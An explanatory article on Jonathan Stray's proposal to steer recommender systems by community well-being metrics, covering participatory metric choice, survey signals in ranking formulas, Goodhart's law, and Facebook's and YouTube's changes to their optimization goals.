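# Jonathan Stray's proposal to optimize AI systems for community well-being

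## What Stray proposed in 2020

Software that maximizes or minimizes a single number may harm people whose interests that number leaves out. A navigation app that minimizes each driver's travel time, for example, may send a stream of cars down a formerly quiet street without accounting for the people who live there. The same problem arises with recommender systems, which select and order posts, videos, news or products for each user. Engineers give such a system an objective function, a formula that scores each possible output, and the system looks for the output with the highest score. On many platforms the formula has rested mainly on engagement, meaning behavior that the platform records in normal use, such as clicks, comments, shares and time spent. Engagement is easy to count, but it doesn't show whether a person regrets an evening spent on videos, and it leaves out people who never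 open the app.

In *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* (2020), Jonathan Stray proposed that companies steer AI systems by measures of how well people are living, and that they choose those measures together with the people affected. Stray wrote the paper at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of companies, universities, media and civil-society organizations. Its donors include Facebook and Google.

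The paper's goal is community well-being, or how well a group of people is living. The group may share a place, like the residents of a town, or an interest, like the members of an online forum or a labor union. Community well-being includes health, income, safety, civic life and the environment, as well as people's own satisfaction. A well-being metric is a defined, repeatable measure of some part of this, such as a town's voter turnout or the average rating people give their satisfaction with life on a scale from 0 to 10.

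Stray's central idea is to use one such metric both as a target for the managers who run the system and, where possible, as a term in the system's objective function. Stray combines the two because companies already manage their teams by numerical targets, so the people and the software together form one optimizing system. A team responsible for a well-being score may find that the best way to raise it is to change something other than the objective function, for example by replacing the personalized feed with a chronological list. If a company adds a well-being term to the objective function but still rewards the team for the time users spend on the system, the team has an incentive to reduce that term's weight.

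Some readers will dislike the idea of a company managing its users' inner lives by numbers. Stray addressed this worry in *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*, a plain-language version of the argument published by the Partnership on AI. He replied that large-scale optimization is already under way, and that ignoring its effects is unlikely to be better than trying to correct them, even with mistakes. This is a good argument against leaving things as they are, but a weaker one against people who want less optimization altogether, since a company could adopt the chronological list without measuring anybody's happiness.

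### The process

The proposal has six parts. First, a company identifies a community, which means deciding who belongs to it. With billions of users, including all of them would hide the system's effects on the residents of one city, one age group or one profession. It would also leave out non-users, such as the people on the quiet street. Stray gives no rule for choosing the community and asks only that companies make their choice explicit before they intervene.

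Next, the company and the community select a metric. Participation probably matters most here, because the metric turns a vague aim into a concrete problem. A company cannot know which parts of life people care about most, or what they would give up for them, without asking, and people are less likely to accept a measure they didn't help choose. Established measures may cost too much to collect or may not fit the product, and a custom measure may not track what it was meant to. For example, a polarization score can fall because a minority has stopped speaking. Consultation may also give the community little real influence. *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (2021), which drew on interviews with researchers and practitioners, found that constraints from the top of the organization largely determined what could be discussed and who took part.

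Managers then use the metric to measure the performance of the team that builds and runs the system. As with any target, people may chase short-term gains, or learn to raise the number without improving what it is meant to measure, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. Stray's main safeguard is for managers to keep watching the metric and replace it when it stops working.

In the fourth step, engineers may write the metric into the objective function or use measured results to judge wider changes to the product. A large platform has no single formula to edit, since dozens or hundreds of trained models may affect what a user sees, though a few high-level goals usually govern the main output. An incomplete metric risks doing more damage in code than in a manager's report, because software optimizes a narrow goal much harder than a person would.

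After the change, the company has to find out how it affected people, which Stray calls corporate social science. If life satisfaction among a platform's users rises from 6.0 to 6.3 after a change to the algorithm, the platform may not be the cause. A standard from the engineering body IEEE suggests comparing users with non-users over the same period. If non-users went from 6.1 to 6.3, the estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. This method assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is a strong assumption when people choose whether to join. In 2020, Stray knew of no published example of the method being used. A later experiment, with Stray among its researchers, avoided the problem by randomly assigning people to algorithms.

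Evaluation may show that the company needs to change the metric. The Partnership on AI post gives the example of gig workers, whose income can vary from week to week. A platform might adopt a measure of income stability and spread demand more evenly among workers. Once stability was no longer their main concern, the platform would have to change the measure.

The last part, transparency, applies to all the others. The company should disclose enough for the community to take part and to hold it accountable. This is the weakest point of the design, because nobody outside the company enforces the process and a company with disappointing results has an obvious reason to withhold them. When the paper appeared, Facebook and YouTube, the two companies that Stray credits with trying something similar, had published no evaluation of the effects on well-being.

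### Why user control is not enough

Stray regards giving users control through better settings as essential but insufficient, partly because most people will leave most settings alone. The defaults have to be good because they determine what those people see.

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2017 study for the finding that no more than a few percent of users ever touch most recommender controls. That figure is old, and the controls may be as much the reason for it as the users. Stray and colleagues suspect that companies have invested too little in controls, and suggest that more people would use a setting if they could see at once how it changed their recommendations. Stray also allowed in the 2020 paper that people might one day describe what they want in ordinary language, which is far more practical now than it was then. Even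 if half of all users did so, the other half would still get the default. Somebody therefore has to choose a default, but it doesn't follow that a well-being metric is the right way to choose it.

The other half of the case is that choices that are good for each person can add up to a bad result for everyone. The argument is strongest where the harm falls on outsiders. Even if drivers had perfect control over their navigation app, the residents of the quiet street would be no better off, because they have no settings to adjust. The argument is weaker for news. Feeds that please every reader may produce a more divided public, but that is an empirical claim, and Stray does not support the general point with a test on a recommender system. He draws instead on the political economist Elinor Ostrom's work on collective action and on social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual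 preferences.

A company cannot measure community well-being by adding up individual scores, because some of what matters depends on how people relate to each other. A town might have two political camps whose members are content among themselves but unwilling to deal with the other side. Everybody might report a life satisfaction of 8 out of 10 while the town fails to agree on repairing its bridge. Averages also hide who gains and who loses, so a small improvement for millions can outweigh serious harm in one city.

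An overall average can even rise when every group is worse off. Suppose a new feed lowers satisfaction from 5.0 to 4.8 among younger users and from 8.0 to 7.8 among older users. If 80% of the people on the old feed are younger and 80% of those on the new feed are older, average satisfaction is 5.6 on the old feed and 7.2 on the new one. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, and it is one reason Stray insists on defining the community, and the groups within it, at the start.

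### Two worked examples: news and shopping

Stray applied the method to two hypothetical systems. One is a national news recommender meant to help citizens form better-informed opinions and become more tolerant of people they disagree with. The first difficulty is identifying the community, because news readers belong to many overlapping communities, organized around regions and topics, with different concerns at any given moment.

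Choosing a metric is harder still. Software can estimate each article's political position, and a simple measure of diversity is the average distance between all pairs of articles in a reader's feed. On a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right), three articles at −0.8, 0 and 0.7 have pairwise distances of 0.8, 0.7 and 1.5, which average 1.0. For three articles at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the average is only about 0.13.

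This number measures what the system shows readers, but not how it affects them. A 2018 experiment by the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarization, so a recommender could score well on diversity while making its readers less tolerant. Well-being indices already include voter turnout, which an earlier experiment had shown Facebook messages could raise, but turnout is only loosely connected with tolerance. Stray would rather measure polarization or tolerance directly. Since the existing well-being frameworks included neither, somebody would first have to develop and validate the measures.

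The second example is an online shop that steers customers toward products with a lower carbon footprint. The aim is clearer here, and many people who never shop there would also benefit. A simple version would rank each product by its expected profit minus a penalty for its emissions. Methods for estimating a product's footprint exist, but in 2020 no database covered the millions of items that a large retailer sells. Machine learning might fill the gap by extrapolating from a smaller set of products whose footprints are known.

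A retailer would also want to know what the change would cost. It could test the new ranking on past sales, but Stray points out that if the current ranking earns the most on that data, any other ranking must earn the same or less. But those sales were made when footprints did not affect rankings. Once they do, some customers may buy more from the shop or pay extra for greener goods, and manufacturers have a reason to supply them. As a precedent, the paper cites organic farming, which was 22–35% more profitable worldwide than conventional farming despite higher production costs. This shows that such markets can exist, but it is weak evidence about a retailer that reorders its search results, because organic farmers sell under a label that buyers already know and pay more for.

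The Partnership on AI post suggests minimizing carbon per unit of revenue, a metric that can improve even as total emissions rise. If a shop goes from emitting 100 tonnes on $1 million of sales to 150 tonnes on $2 million, its carbon per dollar falls by a quarter, but its emissions rise by half. A community that cares about the climate would presumably want to know this before agreeing to the metric.

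### Participation, and whether it can grow

Stray's model for community participation is a food-donation project in Pittsburgh. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (*WeBuildAI*, 2019) worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit whose volunteer drivers carry surplus food from shops and canteens to charities. Staff matched donations to charities by hand, often based on convenience, and 20% of the charities received 70% of the donations. The organization wanted software that would spread the food more fairly without sending volunteers on longer trips.

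The researchers recruited 23 participants from the staff, donors, volunteers and receiving charities. Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of possible recipients and chose which should get the food, given facts such as travel time, the poverty rate in the area and the time since the last donation. Software used the answers to build a model of that person's priorities. Participants could also write a scoring rule by hand, and those who did later chose between the rule and the model, depending on which represented them better.

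For every new donation, each person's model ranks all the eligible charities, and the Borda rule combines the rankings. With m options, the option in position k receives m − k points. If one model ranks three charities a, b, c and another ranks them b, c, a, then a gets 2 points, b gets 3 and c gets 1, so b comes first. A human dispatcher sees the leading options and makes the final decision.

The votes were weighted by role. All but one of the participants who gave a view thought that influence should depend on a person's role, and on average they assigned 46% of it to the staff, 24% to the charities, 19% to the volunteers and 11% to the donors. The study included three staff members and eight charities, so each staff member's model had about 15% of the vote and each charity's had 3%.

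Lee and colleagues tested the resulting algorithm on 1,760 past donations. The Gini index, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 100 when one recipient gets everything, was 68 for the human dispatchers and 42 for the algorithm. The algorithm also sent food to poorer areas, and its median trip was slightly shorter, at 5.5 miles compared with 6.15. These results are from simulations, and the researchers had not yet deployed the system when they published.

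The case also falls short of Stray's own standard. The people who eat the food had no vote. The charities spoke for them, because 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for the recipients and the recipients knew little about how the deliveries worked. The method of asking influenced the answers too. One staff member favored poverty and income when she wrote abstract rules, but travel time when she compared concrete cases. Finally, the participants weighed priorities for a single decision, which is a narrower task than choosing a measure of how well they live.

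Van der Maden, Lomas and Hekkert later came closer to that task. Their 2023 paper, *A framework for designing AI systems that support community wellbeing*, describes a loop in which a community measures its well-being, acts on the results and measures again. During the COVID-19 pandemic, they built one at Delft University of Technology, which had over 33,000 students and staff. They drew on interviews with about 15 students and 7 staff members, and on the priorities of the university's leaders, to design a survey called My Wellness Check. About 40 students then went through a draft and criticized it aloud. After each round, 20 to 40 people from across the university read the written answers and proposed actions. When the survey showed that working conditions at home strongly predicted well-being, the university paid for ergonomic chairs and desks.

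In a randomized comparison with 1,719 students, answers to My Wellness Check accounted for 75% of the variation in life satisfaction, compared with 51% and 42% for two standard questionnaires. Part of that lead was to be expected, because the designers had learned from earlier rounds which questions predicted life satisfaction. It is unknown whether the whole loop helped students. Their average life satisfaction fell from 6.4 in June 2020 to 5.3 in March 2021 and recovered to 6.1 that November, but the pandemic was changing at the same time, and van der Maden and colleagues say they cannot attribute the recovery to their system. The loop also didn't include a recommender system. People read the results and decided what to do, so the case supports the participatory half of the proposal but doesn't test the algorithmic half.

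Both projects were small next to a platform with billions of users, and many researchers doubt that the approach can grow that far. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) records doubts about whether meaningful participation is feasible at the scale and speed of many AI systems. The main sessions in Pittsburgh took roughly four hours per person, at $10 an hour, so paying a billion users to do the same would cost about $40 billion in payments alone. The software took five seconds to make each recommendation and handled about eight factors that people could understand, whereas a feed must appear almost at once and may depend on hundreds of factors. Stray conceded in the Partnership on AI post that there is no obvious way to put such a choice to a billion people, and that it is unclear even how to word the question.

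The best reply is that not everyone has to be asked. A community has to choose the metric only occasionally and does not have to vote on every ranking. A random sample can often stand in for the whole community, because its accuracy depends on its own size and hardly at all on the size of the population. A sample of 1,000 respondents gives a margin of error of about three percentage points for a city or for a billion people. For questions that call for discussion, citizens' assemblies offer a precedent. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) reports that they usually have 50 to 200 members and have made good recommendations on contentious subjects such as climate policy. *Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders* (2025) applies sampling to Stray's own news example. It proposes that a representative panel of the public score stories for their civic value and that those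 scores influence the ranking.

Sampling answers the objection about cost but not two others. A panel of 1,000 drawn from a billion users would include, on average, one person from a city with a million users, so it would still miss local harms unless the platform ran many panels. *The Right to AI* (2025) suggests combining local autonomy with common guidelines, which could help with this problem, but it only sketches the idea. The harder problem is power, because a company can ignore a panel's advice. *Participatory AI* (2025) cites a review which found that most projects inform or consult people without sharing control with them. Stray and colleagues wrote in 2022 that methods for choosing metrics with stakeholders were not well developed. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) proposed the Pittsburgh voting rule as one way to govern AI systems built from many people's models,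 but its researchers had assembled and run the systems themselves.

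## How a well-being measure becomes part of a ranking algorithm

To steer a feed toward well-being, a company first has to measure well-being. The simplest method is to ask people to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10. Stray considers this question trustworthy because the answers correlate with how people make major life decisions, are similarly reliable across cultures, and carry enough information to help governments evaluate policies. But if a town's average score falls, the score alone doesn't show whether the cause is lost jobs, dirty air or loneliness.

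Broader indices measure different aspects of well-being separately. The OECD, an organization of 38 mostly rich countries, launched one such index, the *Better Life Index*, in 2011 and revised it in 2025. The version Stray described in 2020 included rooms per person, air pollution, life expectancy and whether people feel safe walking alone at night. The current version has 24 headline indicators in 11 dimensions. The work and job quality dimension, for instance, combines the employment rate, the gender wage gap and long paid working hours. The OECD rescales each indicator from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, then averages the indicators within each dimension.

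Visitors to the index's website rate how much each dimension counts, from 0 to 10. If someone rates knowledge and skills 10 and the other ten dimensions 5 each, knowledge and skills has a weight of 10/60, or about 17%. Stray wants communities to make this kind of choice, but on the website each visitor makes it alone.

IEEE published its standard for applying well-being measures to AI, IEEE 7010, in 2020. Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues explain in *IEEE 7010* (2020) that it is a "recommended practice", so organizations do not have to follow it. An organization first identifies the people who use its system and others the system might affect, and interviews them. It then picks indicators from twelve domains, including health, work, community and government, and gives a reason for each choice. Finally, it collects baseline data and tracks the indicators over time. Schiff and colleagues, who served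 on the working group behind the standard, acknowledge that national indicators may not suit a product that affects few people, so the standard lets organizations adapt them.

### Why these measures can't rank posts

A recommender system has to score each candidate post for a particular user, but measures such as life satisfaction and voter turnout describe people and places rather than posts. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* (2025) notes that even the goal of keeping users entertained is too general to determine which posts to show each user.

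Well-being measures are also slow and expensive to collect. Suppose somebody sees 200 posts a day and answers the life-satisfaction question every three months. Each answer then covers about 18,000 posts and doesn't show which of them affected the person's well-being. A new job or an illness in those three months would probably affect the answer more than the feed did.

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which Stray co-wrote, came out of a workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven major platforms. It reports that ranking changes typically move broad outcomes such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations (SD) after one to six months. The SD measures how much people differ on a scale. If the SD for life satisfaction were 2 points, 0.05 SD would be a tenth of a point. An experiment would need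 about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and about 25,000 in each group to detect one half as large.

Such results don't prove that feeds are harmless, because experiments on individual users miss effects that work through other people, such as publishers changing what they produce to suit the ranking. Narrower outcomes are also easier to change. According to one platform at the workshop, reducing unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers is possible, but raising general well-being is quite difficult.

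Broad measures can still help a company judge the system as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four uses of a metric: as a goal for a team or the whole company, as a team's target over 6 to 12 months, as a test of whether to launch a feature, and as a term in the ranking formula. The 6-to-12-month target relies on a holdout, a comparison group of users who don't receive the team's changes. Life satisfaction could work in the first two roles, which would be enough for a company to judge managers by it, as Stray proposes. However, the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* reports that most platforms run no holdouts longer than a business quarter.

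### From a survey question to a score

The ranking formula therefore needs a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what the company cares about. Dropping engagement would not remove this need. In their 2022 synthesis, Stray and colleagues argued that it may be impossible to build a system that avoids bad outcomes without also defining good ones, because engineers have to give the system some objective. They merged four earlier lists of values and added others, then asked about 40 experts from the Partnership on AI, but not the communities that the systems affect, to rate them. Well-being is on the list, along with values that can conflict with each other, such as free expression and safety.

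The usual proxy is the answer to an item-level survey, a question about one post or video, such as whether it was worth the user's time. Platforms show the question to a small random sample of users. Random sampling has an advantage over engagement data, because a small fraction of users often produces most of the clicks and comments, and people can manipulate those signals to gain attention.

Engineers then train a model to predict how any user would answer about any item. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes an example. Every day, Meta asks randomly selected people watching short videos to rate, from 1 to 5, how well a video matches their interests. It labels each answer positive or negative and trains a small model on the results. The model's inputs include predictions that the main ranking system already makes.

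Before this, Meta had inferred users' interests with a rule of thumb. Users agreed 48.3% of the time when that rule identified a video as a good match and 63.2% of the time when the new model did, so more than a third of the new model's picks were still wrong. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which means the predictions account for about 4% (0.2 squared) of the variation in answers. Such predictions may help across millions of recommendations, but they are a poor guide to whether one person will value one post.

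The prediction then goes into the ranking score, which is typically a weighted sum:

score(u, i) = w₁p₁(u, i) + w₂p₂(u, i) + … + wₙpₙ(u, i)

Here u is a user and i is an item. Each p is the predicted probability of one response, such as a click, and each w is the weight the company gives to that response. Large platforms often add hundreds more terms and adjustments.

In the following invented example, a click has a weight of 1 and a comment has a weight of 5. The last three columns show the scores as the weight on the survey prediction rises.

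| | Click | Comment | "Worth my time" | Survey weight 0 | Survey weight 1 | Survey weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Post B | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.60 |

With no weight on the survey, post A scores 0.30 + 5 × 0.10 = 0.80 and easily outranks post B, because people are more likely to click and comment on it. At a weight of 1 the posts tie, and at a weight of 2 post B wins. The users' survey answers are the same in all three cases and don't determine the weight, so someone at the company has to choose it. Platforms often look for the weights that keep the most users coming back, but Cunningham and colleagues found no consensus on how to estimate those weights.

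The large weight on comments creates its own problem, because an angry reply counts as much as a friendly one. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026) found that the feed on X, formerly Twitter, amplifies content at odds with many users' own values, especially those of Democrats. One possible reason is that Democrats reply to posts they object to, and the algorithm learns to show them more such posts. The study's evidence fits this explanation but doesn't establish that the replies are the cause.

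Every term in the formula concerns one user's response to one item, and none represents community well-being. Post B would get the same score even if it pleased its readers by making them contemptuous of their neighbors. A company could add a term for effects on other people, but it would first need a way to predict those effects for each post.

The last step is to keep surveying users and compare their new answers with the model's predictions. Several platforms at the workshop had found that the same model worked better for some kinds of content than others, such as cats versus politics, so they might need extra surveys for content where it does badly.

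It is hard to say how commonly platforms use surveys in ranking. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were already using such surveys, and Meta's *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023) confirms that the company combines predictions based on behavior with predictions based on survey feedback. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, which looked at a wider range of platforms, calls the use of surveys as ranking signals "far from pervasive". Surveys take more effort to collect than engagement data, the answers are noisy, and frequent questions annoy people. Some companies use them only to gauge general sentiment. Pinterest also uses them to evaluate new models before launch, by asking whether content is inspiring or personally relevant. Large platforms may well use surveys more than small ones, but neither source shows how much weight the answers get.

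### Validity, reliability and Goodhart's law

A survey question should be reliable, meaning that it gets similar answers when nothing relevant has changed, and valid, meaning that it measures what its designers want to know. A question can be reliable without being valid. For example, someone with an eating disorder might consistently say that dieting videos are worth watching, and the ranking formula would treat this as satisfaction. In the 2022 synthesis, Stray and colleagues ask, but don't answer, whether a platform that could infer the disorder should override what the person says they want.

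Small differences in wording also affect the results. Workshop participants had often found that users answer differently depending on whether they are asked if a post makes them angry or if it would make people angry. On five-point scales, most answers tend to be 4 or 5. A post doesn't have to be very good to be "worth your time," so in practice that question doesn't separate good posts from excellent ones.

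Companies can also word survey questions to get the result they want. Cunningham and colleagues say that a platform can try out questions until it finds an innocuous one that justifies a more controversial intervention. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers tracked its other measures of misinformation. In a 15-day test in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12% when Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political content. But users who answer such questions haven't helped choose the metric, which Stray's process requires them to do, and may not know how the platform will use their answers.

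Even a good survey question may become a less accurate measure of well-being once the ranking depends on it, as Goodhart's law predicts. Suppose users tend to value long cooking videos. When the ranking starts to reward predicted value, creators may pad their videos to make them longer. Users will rate the padded videos lower, so engineers can find the error in new survey answers and retrain the model. Now suppose creators learn to end each video with a flattering message that gets high ratings but does nobody any good. The predictions will match the survey answers, so comparing the two won't reveal the problem. To notice it, the company would need a separate measure of users' well-being, such as life satisfaction, which is slow to register changes and can miss small ones.

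Stray expects companies to be able to replace a failing metric, because people always supervise commercial systems and can change the objective. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) shows how this works and why it is slow. It describes three phases that recur across large recommenders. Designers identify a problem, build a way to detect it, and adjust the system to show more or less of the content in question. To detect clickbait, an early example, companies first used simple signals, such as how soon people returned after clicking. Later they trained models on examples people had labeled as clickbait, which worked better.

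By this account, designers usually deal with problems one at a time, often after they are widespread. Developing a new metric, collecting data and training a model can take months or years. The fix may cause new problems, as when a company switches from maximizing clicks to maximizing time spent and replaces clickbait with compulsive use. Designers also tend to notice the problems that affect them and the people they know. Replacing a metric also makes earlier results hard to compare with later ones, a problem the OECD warns users of its index about.

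To prevent problems before they arise, the 2021 paper suggests better standard measures, more participation by users, systems that learn people's values through ongoing interaction, and more reflective feedback. For example, a platform might show people a summary of what they watched over the past month and ask how well it matched their goals. Their answers would probably reflect well-being better than ratings of the latest video, though each person would still be judging only their own use.

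### Do surveys keep users coming back?

A company will adopt a survey term more readily if it improves retention, meaning that users keep returning to the platform. Cunningham and colleagues found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement retains users better than a chronological feed. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed in 2020, the time they spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Few companies are likely to give up engagement altogether, so the practical question is whether adding surveys to it helps.

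The workshop paper's summary says that surveys can increase retention further, but the evidence in the body is weaker. Several platforms reported that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but not every survey did, and the result depended on the survey's wording and the platform's definition of retention. Such a correlation doesn't prove that changing the ranking would bring users back. Cunningham and colleagues say they know of no clear public evidence on this point.

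Meta has since published results from a test with more than 10 million users. Its interest-matching model raised the number of high survey ratings by 5.4%, cut low ratings by 6.84% and increased total engagement by 5.2%. Meta says retention also improved but gives no figure.

For *Retentive Relevance* (2026), Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta asked users how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. They then tested whether the answers helped to predict who would come back the next day. A model without any survey data was right 78% of the time, and adding the answers raised its accuracy to 83%. Answers to a different question, about whether a video was worth the user's time, made no difference.

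The team then trained a model to predict the new answers and used it to adjust the ranking of videos. If the predicted probability p of a positive answer was above 0.76, the video got a fixed bonus. If p was below 0.38, the video lost points in proportion to 0.38 − p. In between, the score stayed the same. After 14 days, sessions per user were up by 0.030%, with a margin of error of 0.026, or about one extra session for every 3,300. Reports of objectionable content fell by 1.36%.

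This is public evidence that a survey term can improve retention, but the effect is tiny and barely distinguishable from zero, and 14 days is a short time. Facebook once gave a random group of users a ranking with fewer measures of content quality. After a month, that group was more active than other users by most metrics, but after two years it was less active overall.

The question itself is a bigger problem for Stray's proposal. It asks people how likely they are to return, which is what the company wants them to do, and someone who regrets a habit but can't break it could truthfully answer "very likely". On this evidence, the question that is most useful to the business is a worse measure of well-being than the one about time well spent, which did not predict return.

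### Ranking by what users say they want

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) examined what a feed might look like if a platform overcame these problems and showed people what they say they want. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement-based algorithm and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants rated the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from. For each tweet, they said whether they wanted to see others like it, what emotions it expressed, and, if it was political, how it made them feel about each side.

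Users rated the tweets the algorithm chose only slightly higher overall than the chronological ones (by 0.06 SD), but rated its political tweets lower (by 0.18 SD). Milli and colleagues also found that the algorithm's tweets were angrier (by 0.47 SD), more partisan (by 0.24 SD) and more hostile to the reader's political opponents (by 0.24 SD), and that they left readers feeling worse about those opponents (by 0.17 SD).

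The researchers then built a third list for each person from the roughly 20 tweets that person had rated. A tweet scored 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not. The ten highest-scoring tweets formed the new list, with ties broken at random. Its tweets were less angry, partisan and hostile than those in the engagement-based list.

The improvement came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. Readers got more of what they wanted, but the new list and the engagement-based one did not differ significantly in how the tweets made readers feel about either side.

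The experiment's limits could have affected this result. About half of the tweets in the pool had been selected for engagement, so there may have been few civil posts from the other side to choose from. A platform would have many more to choose from. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they rated tweets in a survey instead of using a re-ranked feed over time.

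Milli and colleagues tried changing how the method broke ties. When several tweets had the same user rating, they ranked tweets that didn't express hostility toward political opponents first, instead of ordering them at random. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. Because the users' ratings still took priority, the change didn't lower the satisfaction that the survey measured.

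## What happened when Facebook and YouTube changed their goals

The 2020 proposal rests on two cases in which a large platform changed what it was trying to maximize. Stray reconstructed both from company posts, published interviews, an earnings call and papers by employees. A year later, leaked documents revealed far more about how Facebook's change had worked.

### Facebook and "meaningful social interactions"

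Facebook based its change on the claim that social media is good or bad for people depending on how they use it. Ginsberg and Burke (2017), two researchers at the company, argued in *Hard Questions* that active use, such as exchanging messages and comments with friends, tends to help, while passive use, such as scrolling without interacting, may make people feel worse. In one experiment they cited, students who spent ten minutes reading Facebook were in a worse mood at the end of the day than students who posted or talked to friends there. In the company's study with Carnegie Mellon University, people who sent or received more messages, comments and posts reported improvements in loneliness, depression and social support.

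In January 2018, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced that he was changing the goal of Facebook's product teams from helping people find relevant content to helping them have more "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. The News Feed, Facebook's main stream of posts, would favor posts that people were likely to discuss with friends. Zuckerberg presented the change as a sacrifice, saying he expected people to spend less time on Facebook.

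Facebook told investors that it had cut time spent on the platform by roughly 5%, or 50 million hours a day, in the last quarter of 2017. Stray took the drop as a sign that the new goal had real influence. But the drop came from changes to video recommendations and other quality changes made before the MSI formula launched in early 2018, so it doesn't measure the formula's effect.

### YouTube and user satisfaction

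YouTube once optimized its recommender for video views. In 2011, the engineering executive Cristos Goodrow argued that it should maximize watch time instead, because viewers are happier watching seven minutes of a ten-minute video than all of a one-minute video. YouTube later set a target of a billion hours of watch time a day. In 2016 alone, its engineers found around 150 small improvements, some raising watch time by as little as 0.2%.

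Stray doubts that watch time tracks happiness. Research on television has found that people with limited self-control watch more than they think is good for them. YouTube came to a similar view, and in 2015 began using surveys that asked whether people were satisfied with particular recommendations. By 2019 its engineers were describing two groups of objectives, engagement and satisfaction. But the satisfaction group included likes, which are ordinary user behavior, so it was only partly a break with engagement.

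YouTube also stopped recommending tabloid-style videos, such as one called "World's Worst Parents" whose preview image showed a baby in a pot on a stove. Watch time was down half a percent after three weeks, but within three months it had risen above its earlier level. Goodrow attributed the increase to people finding more satisfying videos. Stray cites this as evidence that a responsible change need not cost a company money in the long run. The evidence is encouraging but thin, because the account comes from an executive who backed the decision and doesn't describe a comparison group, and the change removed one kind of video rather than testing a well-being metric.

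Stray criticized both companies in the 2020 paper. Neither had reported consulting the people it meant to benefit or published results, even on its own measure, and both were measuring individuals rather than communities. YouTube hadn't mentioned well-being, so Stray had to assume that satisfaction was close enough. The cases therefore showed that a large platform would change its goal and accept some loss of engagement, at least for a while, but not that anybody was better off as a result.

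### How Facebook calculated MSI

In 2021, Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed a large collection of internal documents to US regulators and Congress, and news organizations obtained copies. Facebook had said on an earnings call that its meaningful social interactions (MSI) metric would count the interactions that people reported as meaningful, using a survey panel of thousands. But the documents showed that the company calculated MSI as a points total.

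In *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz reported the weights that an internal Facebook note of December 2017 gave to each kind of interaction. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text earned 5, and a reply to an event invitation earned 15. A "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30, and a comment needed at least about five words to count as significant. Shorter comments earned less, but according to Merrill and Oremus's *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (2021), even a one-character comment was worth 15 likes until 2020. Facebook multiplied the points by a number that depended on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

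In an invented example where interactions between friends count in full, a photo of a new baby gets 100 likes and 4 long comments, which earn it 100 + 4 × 30 = 220 points. A political post gets 10 likes, 10 angry reactions and 20 long comments from friends who are arguing with each other. It earns 10 + 10 × 5 + 20 × 30 = 660 points, three times as many as the photo, from fewer than half as many responses.

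If the people arguing belonged to the same group, the political post would still win, with 330 points. If they were strangers, it would earn 198 and narrowly lose, though three more long comments would put it ahead again.

The team had little more than a month to choose these weights. It surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about what feedback they found meaningful to give and to receive. People cared more about who interacted with them than about the type of interaction, and many placed little value on reshares of their posts. The team apparently didn't ask about the content of posts or comments, a gap that Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society pointed out to Metz.

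Facebook also estimated how many more posts each kind of feedback would lead people to write, using experiments that gave some people's posts extra likes or comments. The weights therefore partly reflected what kept people posting. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen during 2017, which was a problem for the business. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz found from training videos and memos that reversing this decline was another motive for the change. One employee explained in a training video how the two motives can coincide: "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them."

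### What Facebook's researchers found

MSI worked at first by Facebook's usual measures. In tests in August 2018, the company found that MSI had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. In India, though, it was reducing daily use on Android phones. Facebook responded there by relying less on MSI and recommending more video, which was the main example of the passive use that the new goal was supposed to reduce. By the end of September, it was using a similar mix in 11 countries.

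Users found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant ones, as Facebook had hoped, but in repeated surveys during the summer of 2018, many said the quality of their feeds had gone down.

That November, a researcher asked in a memo whether Facebook rewarded outrage. Links to the online publisher BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments under them were more negative, and the same was true across 13 other popular publishers and sites. This is only a correlation, and a shocking story might attract both clicks and angry comments. But it gave publishers a reason to provoke people, and the researcher warned that some would do so "at the expense of their audience's wellbeing". BuzzFeed's chief executive had complained of the same pressure that fall, although BuzzFeed had a commercial interest in how Facebook ranked its posts.

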